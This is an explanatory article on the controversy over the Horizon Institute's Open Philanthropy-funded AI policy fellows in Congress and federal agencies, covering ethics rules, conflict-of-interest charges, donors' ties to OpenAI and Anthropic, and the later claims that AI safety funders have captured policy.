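# The Horizon fellowship controversy: who pays AI policy staff in Washington, and whether AI safety funders have captured policy

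## The fellowship and what Politico reported in October 2023

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that trains specialists in artificial intelligence, biotechnology and other emerging technologies, and pays their salaries while they work full time in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, co-founded it in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that treats advanced AI as a possible source of global catastrophe. On October 13, 2023, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about Horizon fellows in the offices of senators who were working on AI legislation. Ethics watchdogs and some AI researchers called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Horizon answered that it pursues no policy goals and that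 the offices direct the fellows' work. The dispute has since widened into an argument over whether AI companies or the donors who fund work on AI's dangers are capturing American AI policy.

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, much of it through their foundation, Good Ventures. The grantmaker renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many effective altruists give to global health or farm animal welfare. Others are most concerned about events that could kill or disempower much of humanity, especially engineered pandemics and advanced AI. Open Philanthropy has supported all of these causes.

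Regulatory capture means steering public rules toward a private group's interests and away from the public interest. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry tends to acquire regulation and shape it for its own benefit, because it has a great deal to gain from the state's power to subsidize it and keep out its rivals, while each member of the public loses too little from any one rule to organize against it. Stigler was writing about profit-seeking producers, so his theory is an awkward fit for a foundation that gives its money away.

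### From Open Philanthropy's program to Horizon

The fellowship is older than the institute. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for its own technology policy fellowship and openly explained why. It counted the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society among its top priorities, expected US government policy to shape those technologies, and wanted people who cared about such effects to try careers in policy. It told candidates for congressional posts that they might research issues, prepare for hearings, build coalitions and draft legislation.

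In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the fellowship's first class (Open Philanthropy, 2022). The money covered grants to fellows and some of their hosts, as well as the cost of running the program. Of the 15 fellows, ten went to think tanks such as the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, three to executive agencies and only two to Congress. Ten specialized in AI and five in biosecurity.

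Zwetsloot ran the program. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said the idea came from an earlier job at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank whose main funder was also Open Philanthropy. While hiring there in 2019, he kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot had no charity through which to run a fellowship, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate one, at arm's length by his account. After one round, he moved it into a separate nonprofit, Horizon, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy and a plan to find other donors. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first independent year.

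### How a fellowship works

The selection process has changed little since then. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) contains the call for applications for the class that starts work in 2027. Applicants need expertise in a technology but no policy experience. They choose one of three tracks (Congress, the executive branch or think tanks), answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and complete a short paid work test.

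The fellows Horizon selects then train part time for about ten weeks, mostly online, while keeping their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, and finish with a weekend in Washington, where they meet people already in the field. After that, matching fellows with host offices takes about two months. The fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. The offices choose among the candidates themselves, and most fellows get several offers.

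Horizon pays fellows a full-time salary once their placement starts. A placement lasts a year, with the possibility of a second, and a fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the next in Congress. Junior fellows, usually recent graduates, start with six months and can work only at think tanks. Under Horizon's terms, the host office supervises and directs all of a fellow's work. Any influence Horizon has on policy must therefore come through its choice of fellows, the ten weeks of training and the contacts it supplies.

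In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, and junior fellows earned $70,000. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterward. For the 2027 class, those salaries are $130,000 and $78,000. A new level for senior fellows, who typically have at least 12 years of experience, pays $190,000 or more.

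The program has grown from its 15 original members. In a job advertisement for its 2026 expansion, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said it had made more than 80 placements since 2022 and planned to train and place another 35 fellows that year, its largest class. It has also added an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with government or policy experience in executive branch offices as quickly as possible. According to Horizon, over 90 percent of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, so fellows often stay in Washington after their fellowships end.

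### The October 2023 article

Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) described the placements in a Fortune article, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading the Senate's inquiry into how to regulate AI. His three main partners were Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Each of the three had a fellow who worked on AI or a closely related issue.

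A fourth fellow worked for Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat on the Judiciary Committee. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a government license to develop the most advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come to Congress straight from OpenAI, whose chief executive had told senators in May that he favored licensing. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the House Science Committee and on the Senate Commerce Committee.

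The placements are the best-established part of the story, and some had been public for more than a year. In 2022, as the first class was starting work, Open Philanthropy posted a biography of every fellow and named their host. The entry for Heinrich's office describes a physicist from the chipmaker Nvidia who would support the senator's technology and energy portfolio and the Senate AI Caucus. Another fellow went to a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", which is hard to reconcile with that public page, though perhaps few people on Capitol Hill had read it. The phrase "closely related issue" could also cover fellows who had little to do with AI rules, since a third of the first class worked on biosecurity.

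Bordelon's larger claim, that the fellows were closely tied to "a powerful influence network" pushing Washington to concentrate on AI's long-term risks, was an inference. A common funder, overlapping careers and the emphasis on long-term effects in the 2021 call for applicants give it some support. But working in a senator's office does not prove that a fellow changed the senator's position; that would require a draft, a memo or a witness.

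The article also linked the network to leading AI companies. In one well-documented link, Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit lab. Critics believed the fellows served OpenAI's interests, but the grant does not show that. They also feared that attention to distant dangers would delay rules that would bind the companies sooner.

### The wider network and RAND

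Bordelon also traced tens of millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy to research organizations that advise the government, including CSET; the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which specializes in defense; and RAND, a large nonprofit that has worked for the Pentagon since the 1940s. At RAND he pointed to Jeff Alstott, an information scientist who had urged Congress to adopt licensing for the most advanced AI. This, at least, was a definite policy demand from someone at an organization that took Open Philanthropy's money. A week later, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded AI policy groups had sprung up in the capital, most of them with links to effective altruism. Those groups set out to influence regulation, an aim that Horizon disclaims.

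In another Politico article on RAND in December 2023, Bordelon reported that it had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. He also reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had told staff at an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week. His remark also appears in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Matheny had founded CSET and once sat on Horizon's advisory board. The RAND case is considerably stronger evidence that Open Philanthropy's grantees shaped policy than the list of fellows, because it includes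 an insider's account of the effect. However, it concerns expert advice to the White House and doesn't show what fellows did in the Senate.

### The legal basis for outside-paid staff

Bordelon attributed the fellowships to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which he said allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill and in federal agencies. Lazzaro repeated the explanation, and so did the Washington Examiner two years later. The explanation is correct for federal agencies but wrong for congressional offices.

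The Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Assignments to and from States*, lets the head of a federal agency take on an employee of an outside organization for up to two years and extend the assignment for up to two more. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its main functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments or to universities concerned with public management. "Federal agency" covers the executive agencies, the military departments, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The government's personnel office can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch. The list does not include committee staffs or the offices of senators and representatives.

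Both chambers of Congress let offices accept fellows paid by outside sponsors, as an exception to their ban on unofficial office accounts, meaning private money or services that supplement an office's public budget. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Senate Ethics Manual* (2003) covers fellows in its chapter on that ban, and the House Committee on Ethics' *House Ethics Manual* (2022) traces the House exception to a 1977 advisory opinion. An office may accept a fellow if the program mainly serves the fellow's education and gives no undue advantage to special interests. The office should not assign duties that bring the sponsor any "direct or indirect benefit" beyond the fellow's own learning. In one of the House manual's examples, a drug company pays its scientist to spend a year with the Science Committee, which may accept her if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit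 the company.

That example suggests the House had in mind a mid-career employee on loan, whereas Horizon recruits its fellows in order to place them. But another example in the manual allows a visiting fellow whose only income is a stipend from an educational program, so the difference probably doesn't disqualify Horizon's fellows.

The Senate's definition fits Horizon more closely. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021) defines a fellow as anyone who works in the Senate on a fellowship from an outside entity, such as a foundation. The supervising senator judges whether the program is mainly educational or mainly a way to get the office's work done. Rule XLI (U.S. Senate, *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*) requires a fellow who works full time for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The supervisor must report who pays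 the fellow and how much when the work starts, every quarter, and when it ends.

Senate guidance also bars fellows from working on issues "related to the interest of the individual company or industry providing such ...", and tells offices to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, a 2016 investigation by the Project On Government Oversight, quotes that passage. The group is a watchdog that places fellows in Congress itself. The investigation also shows that IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, has sent fellows to congressional offices since 1974. The Senate's wording suits an engineers' association or a weapons contractor, but it is much less clear whether a foundation's concern about AI counts as the same kind of "interest".

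Congress has enforced its ethics rules for fellows loosely. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* examined 442 Senate reports from April 2016 to July 2018 and found that about 14 percent did not name the source of the fellow's pay. It also checked 230 Senate placements listed in a large science fellowship's alumni directory and found both required forms for only 30 percent of the fellows. The House collected no such forms. Neither chamber required fellowship programs to disclose their donors, so a Senate office could comply fully by naming Horizon on the form and leaving out Open Philanthropy.

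## The conflict-of-interest charge and the replies to it

Tim Stretton, who directed congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft bills or educate lawmakers on subjects where the funder might gain. He thought the Horizon fellows were breaking this rule. "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress," he said, calling that a conflict of interest.

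The rule treats wanting a policy and profiting from it as the same thing. Open Philanthropy clearly wanted something from AI policy. It said so in 2021, and several experts at organizations it funded were asking for licensing, including Alstott and Matheny at RAND and Paul Scharre at CNAS. It is harder to say whether its donors stood to profit, which depends on their ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Stretton assumes they did when referring to the industry's "staffers," but the fellows' salaries came from a foundation funded by a Facebook fortune.

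Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns down prospective donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. His examples of fellows' work had little to do with AI licensing. They included auditing AI tools for equity, studying biotech research in Russia and helping to run the health department's free COVID test and mask program.

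All of this describes Horizon's conduct, whereas Stretton's rule is about the funder's interests. Even if Horizon kept every promise, a fellow would still be working on AI bills with money from a foundation that has strong views about AI. The fundraising policy has the same gap. A donor may not ask for any specific outcome but still expect that more people who worry about catastrophic risks will, over time, change what government does. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for applicants came close to this.

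Still, it's hard to see how Congress could apply Stretton's rule evenly. Zwetsloot and Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, both pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund technology fellows in Congress. Anyone who pays for such fellows probably cares what the government does about technology. A narrower rule would keep fellows away from bills promoted by their funder or groups it pays. It would have barred Blumenthal's fellow from working on the licensing plan but would not have affected most of the others.

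The host offices mostly answered that they were in charge. Heinrich's spokesperson said the fellow always worked under senior staff, and the House Science Committee gave a similar answer. Young's office said its fellow specialized in biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". The Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom it had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. These last two answers are more convincing than the general assurances because they describe the fellows' actual work. Rounds's office did not respond, and Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, the most important case. Photographs from the Senate's closed AI forum in September 2023 showed the fellows from Rounds's and Heinrich's offices in the room.

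The Chronicle also asked about fellows who come straight from big AI companies. Zwetsloot, who had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, answered that former employees can be quite critical of those companies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes one such critic, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic over safety and then spoke at a protest outside its headquarters. But an office still needs to know whether its own fellow holds shares in a former employer or hopes to return there.

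### Disclosure

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman from Colorado, had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their links to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He asked readers to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, using "some ostensibly arm's-length foundation" to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

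Levine replied that Horizon's founders had begun as consultants to Open Philanthropy, but that even then the grantmaker "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows." He would not disclose how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since the first grant, saying the number was "in flux". Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

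Pointing to separation addresses a charge of control, but Skaggs was complaining about disclosure. The Chronicle named two other supporters that November, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, but gave no amounts. The Washington Examiner later reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first independent year. When the two men declined to give figures, Horizon was relying heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna, even if that money was meant to last several years.

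The arrangement's first grant, fellows and host offices were all on public web pages, though, so "mask" is too strong a word. Bordelon found a better example of concealment at RAND. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations set up by the founder of eBay. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and asked the members to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said this was because the draft was not final.

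Skaggs's remedy would take very little effort. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that NBC News adopted something like it that year. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in newsrooms much as Horizon places fellows in Congress, had paid the author of an NBC story about OpenAI's legal threats against its critics. One of those critics, the Future of Life Institute, helps fund Tarbell. After OpenAI complained, NBC added a note about the connection. A Senate office could do the same by listing a fellowship's largest donors beside the fellow's name.

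### How the fellows were chosen

Spokespeople for Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Bordelon that neither group screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But in a document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022, Bordelon found a statement that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the grantmaker's "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". According to the same document, the fellowship also valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to share any particular worldview. By October 2023 the sentence about shared interests was missing from Horizon's page on the fellowship.

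Someone can be interested in catastrophic risks and still conclude that people exaggerate them, so the document does not prove that anyone tested applicants' beliefs. But it does make the denial less reassuring, because a program that advertises a donor's interests will attract people who share them, and even neutral selectors can then end up with a lopsided class. The sentence's removal could mean that Horizon dropped the preference when it became independent, or only that it stopped mentioning it.

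The limited evidence about the fellows' views suggests some variety. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. But the source was anonymous and relied on knowing fellows socially, and a few essays don't show what most fellows think. An anonymous survey of alumni would be more useful.

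The placements were bipartisan. Two of the four senators Bordelon named in the 2023 story were Republicans, although Tani describes it as a story about fellows in Democratic Senate offices. In 2025, the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows who had gone to Republican congressional offices and six who had gone to Democratic ones.

Even if every fellow in a class were worried about AI risk, that would not show that Open Philanthropy told them what to think. Donors often pick people who already agree with them, a point the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* makes about CSET. Donors can do this without giving any instructions, so the promise that host offices direct the fellows' work cannot rule it out.

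### Who would gain from licensing

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime. "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further," she said, with OpenAI and Anthropic among the likely winners. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, agreed that limits on who may work on "risky" AI would favor today's leading companies.

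Levine claimed the reverse. He wrote that rules for the most advanced models would burden companies "that already have vast resources" and so help start-ups and independent researchers, who could be exempt because they build less dangerous systems.

Both claims are about fixed costs. Much of the cost of a license, such as lawyers, security audits and safety tests, is about the same for large and small developers, so it takes a bigger share of a small developer's budget. An exemption removes the cost for developers below a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs $20 million a year and the exemption covers developers who spend less than $50 million.

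| Developer | Yearly spending | Cost with no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | $2 billion | 1% of spending | 1% of spending |
| Challenger | $100 million | 20% of spending | 20% of spending |
| Small start-up | $10 million | 200% of spending | Nothing |

Levine is right about the small start-up, as long as Congress writes the exemption. Raji is right about the challenger, which has to cross the threshold to compete with the leader and then pays the same $20 million out of a much smaller budget. The leader gains overall if keeping challengers away earns it more than that. The start-up's advantage is also worth less if customers want the most capable models, because the start-up stays exempt only by not building them.

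A license can also hurt newcomers in ways the table leaves out. A regulator may take months to decide, or refuse, and an established company can keep selling its existing products while a new one waits. Levine's argument also covered reporting requirements, where it's more convincing because a company that only has to file a report doesn't need permission to start. Some costs also grow with a company's output, so if every new model needs its own tests, companies that release more models pay more.

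The companies themselves disagreed about licensing in 2023. Altman wanted it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, tweeted that June that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners", which is close to Raji's objection. Companies can have tactical reasons for what they say about regulation, but Clark's opposition fits poorly with the theory that Open Philanthropy's network was promoting licenses on Anthropic's behalf. More likely, the advocates wanted fewer developers for safety's sake. Alstott's proposal aimed to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems, and a policy that achieves this will leave the market more concentrated, whatever the motives behind it.

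Raji and Venkatasubramanian also feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from the harm AI was already doing through bias, misinformation, and damage to copyright and privacy. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress would give AI one burst of attention and then move on. RAND's spokesperson answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects. Levine said that many of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantees did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe.

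The RAND reply is true of analysts but doesn't address Venkatasubramanian's point about the shortage of time in Congress. But neither critic named a bill on bias or privacy that had stalled because of the fellows. The critics' side had some access too. Raji attended the Senate's September forum, and later that month civil rights and consumer groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill that Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji complained that this alliance had far less money and was much less organized than Open Philanthropy's network.

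### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

The suspicion that somebody would profit was based on the many connections among OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana in 2016, a year before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. In 2023 Asana and OpenAI shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025).

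The links to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. By October 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior program officer for AI governance and policy, held one of Anthropic's four board seats. Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been roommates with her brother Dario, the company's chief executive. Matheny had just become one of five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to choose some of its directors.

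Levine said it was "misguided" to think that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees were after money. He said that the OpenAI grant bought no equity and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. RAND described Matheny as a "financially disinterested trustee". Moskovitz promised that any returns on his Anthropic investment would go "back into our philanthropic work".

These are good answers to a charge of personal greed, at least for the three men they cover. They do not cover Karnofsky, whose wife owned a founder's share of Anthropic, and they do not fully settle Muehlhauser's position. As an Anthropic director, Muehlhauser had a duty to the company whether or not he owned stock in it, and he also worked on Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants. Open Philanthropy had a published conflict-of-interest policy for its own grantmaking, but a Senate office would still have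 had good reason to want to know about both roles.

Some of these ties have since loosened. Matheny was no longer a trustee by October 2026, when *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed the four members. They included Richard Fontaine, who heads CNAS, an Open Philanthropy grantee. Anthropic's board had grown to seven seats, and the trust had gained the power to elect a majority. Karnofsky has moved to Anthropic, where he led the latest revision of its safety policy, according to *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) in Transformer, a news outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

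The Anthropic shares matter far more than they did in 2023. Bass (2026), a critic who accuses Anthropic of building a "regulatory capture machine", wrote that Good Ventures holds Moskovitz's shares and that their value rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Those figures are unconfirmed, but $7.7 billion is only about 0.8 percent of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May 2026, a believable holding for an early backer. It is also more than the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving had given away in its entire history, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

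If Bass is even roughly right, the conflict of interest will have grown even if Moskovitz fully keeps his promise. He would gain nothing personally, but the foundation that pays for much of the work on AI policy would have more to spend when Anthropic prospers and less when a strict law hurts the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer valued those pledges at $37.8 billion in March 2026, and Coefficient Giving is openly looking for new donors.

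Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A grantmaker could have other reasons to turn down a protest group, so the refusal is weak evidence for her claim. There is also evidence that concern about AI safety does not make people loyal to Anthropic. Nolan reports that prominent safety advocates broke with the company before it went public in November 2026, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

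### The shortage of technical staff

Zwetsloot's broadest defense was that Congress needs the help. Bordelon found that critics of the network also blamed its growth largely on Washington's lack of technical staff. Ideally, Zwetsloot said, government offices would have their own permanent experts, partly "to not be overpowered by corporate lobbying", and he hoped that programs like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. Lazzaro noted that five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 26 times Horizon's first-year budget, though that lobbying covered far more than AI.

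The offices' behavior supports Zwetsloot here. They choose the fellows themselves, and the Senate Commerce Committee kept one on at public expense. An office that turned fellows away would probably have to rely more on lobbyists, who have a more direct stake in the outcome than fellows do.

But the shortage is a reason to pay for experts, and the money doesn't have to come from a donor with views on AI. Congress could pay for them, or a fellowship could limit how much of its budget comes from any one source. Zwetsloot accepted part of this argument in 2023, when he told the Chronicle that fellowships were no long-term substitute for permanent staff. Berger sees a more lasting role for donors. He told Smith that philanthropy should build technical expertise on AI safety before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it had trained.

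## How opponents of AI regulation use the case

Most of Horizon's critics in 2023 wanted stricter regulation of AI's present harms and feared that talk of extinction would help the leading companies. People who want less regulation have since used the same facts to argue instead that the donors who fund AI safety work have captured policy, and that much of the pressure to regulate AI comes from them. By September 2026, senior officials in the Trump administration were making a version of this argument.

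### The claim at its strongest

The best version of this counter-capture claim doesn't require anyone to be greedy or dishonest. A donor with firm views about AI pays for staff in the offices that write AI law, and the staff tend to stay in the field. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for potential donors by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, says that every fellow who had finished the program was still in policy or public service. The donor also funds think tanks that the offices consult and groups that press for regulation, so a Senate aide who wants a second opinion on a fellow's memo may well call another of the donor's grantees.

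Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* describes a hearing that fits this pattern. In September 2023, Alstott, of RAND, testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI's threat to human survival, alongside Dewey Murdick, the executive director of CSET. Both organizations had large grants from Open Philanthropy. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

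Both witnesses may have been sincere. But if one donor picked both organizations partly for their outlook, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between witnesses with no common funder, and a senator who has never heard of the donor will give it the same weight. After several years of such hearings, reports and briefings, Congress could come to believe that experts want regulation much more than they do, and in that sense the donor would have manufactured part of the demand.

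The grants and placements are well documented. The conclusion is harder to support, because it requires evidence that lawmakers would have wanted less regulation if the money had gone elsewhere. CSET also told Bordelon that it had full control of its research and that some of its researchers emphasized AI's present harms, so groups with the same donor do not necessarily promote the same views. Most people who make the counter-capture claim have listed the grants without showing their effect on lawmakers.

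### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, made an early version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), four months before the Politico article. He borrowed an idea the economist Bruce Yandle proposed in 1983. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers benefited because the bans shut down their legal competitors.

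In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source developers. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers supported as a way to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He wrote that those banks are now much larger.

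So far the argument is Stigler's theory with some sincere allies added, and companies still do the capturing. But Andreessen then extended the second category to anyone who earns a salary or receives grants "to foster AI panic", and listed universities, think tanks and activist groups among those paying them. The later claim about safety funders begins here, although he did not mention Horizon.

The analogy fits grant-funded researchers poorly, because a bootlegger makes money from the ban itself, while these researchers get paid whether or not Congress passes anything. One of Andreessen's examples was also poor. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, followed the link and found a project by researchers who already worked at Stanford and had described many benefits of AI along with some dangers. Andreessen would also count as a bootlegger under this test, since he invests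 in companies that lighter rules would help. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the argument that July on a podcast sponsored by his firm.

Andreessen conceded that it was not enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and that the arguments deserved an answer on their merits. Later versions of his case often leave this out. His own answer was that AI is not alive and has no goals, so it cannot want to kill anyone. Whether that is right does not depend on who funds safety researchers.

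### How the left and right read the Politico article

When the article appeared in October 2023, commentators on the left treated it as a story about companies avoiding regulation. The progressive news show The Young Turks discussed Horizon by name, and one speaker said that talk of existential risk was hiding what AI was already doing to workers and to Black people misidentified by police software (TYT 2023). He suggested that the National Labor Relations Board could regulate AI. The headline on the blog Naked Capitalism (2023) described a network infiltrating Congress to create policies that favored Silicon Valley.

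Conservative outlets used the same placements to warn about too much government. The Daily Caller News Foundation named Horizon, called Open Philanthropy "left-wing" and noted that Moskovitz and Tuna gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. The New American, a magazine linked to the John Birch Society, also named Horizon and accused Open Philanthropy of cultivating fear to justify more government control. Yet it also quoted Raji with approval and suggested that companies were stoking fears for profit. The magazine misreported a $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety as $5.2 billion.

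The list of placements shows who employed the fellows and who paid them, but not what they recommended, so it cannot establish which reading is right. Both sides inferred the recommendations from what they already believed about the donor.

### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took up the argument. On October 14, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported his charge that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, and blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. According to Digital Journal, he also accused the company of keeping Democratic-aligned staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda". Dario Amodei responded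 with a long statement. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he promised that Anthropic's models were not politically biased and that the company supported start-ups and American leadership in AI.

In October, Sacks accused a company of using regulation against its competitors, which is capture in Stigler's sense. In November he turned to the donors. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported Sacks's claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. Neither attack mentioned Horizon. The two charges can conflict, because a donor who wants AI development to stop would not want to help a company that sells AI. Sacks can link the charges by pointing to Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, but that link doesn't cover every donor he has in mind.

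The $1 billion figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups working on existential risk from AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors: Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest funder. She concluded that the movement was "top down" and had no grassroots base.

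Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He took the difference as a sign that "propaganda money" had changed American opinion. The comparison is weak, because Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, which gives the same two figures, puts Canada at 40 percent and the Netherlands at 36. Sacks described the campaign as global, so he could say it had reached those countries too, but the poll figures alone cannot show that a campaign caused the wariness in any country.

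Open Philanthropy answered that it saw enormous potential in AI and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the billionaires' main concerns. He added that a risk does not become less serious because some rich people believe in it.

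Adelstein's second point is correct, and a careful defender of the counter-capture claim can accept it. Few senators have time to study the technical arguments, so they judge partly by how many apparently independent experts are worried. If many of those experts share a donor, senators should give their agreement less weight, even though the arguments are no worse. This defense supports disclosing who pays whom, but not calling the concern propaganda.

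### The Washington Examiner and export controls

The 2025 Washington Examiner article on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China, applied the argument directly to Horizon. Many effective altruists support these controls because they worry about China's military use of AI and its lack of limits on research.

The newspaper found two relevant fellows in profiles that Horizon had published. One, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had done work "supporting export controls". The other, a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, had studied whether the controls could reduce risks that combine AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government. The profiles are better evidence than a list of placements because they describe the work, but "supporting" could mean either arguing for the controls or providing staff support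 to a committee that oversees them.

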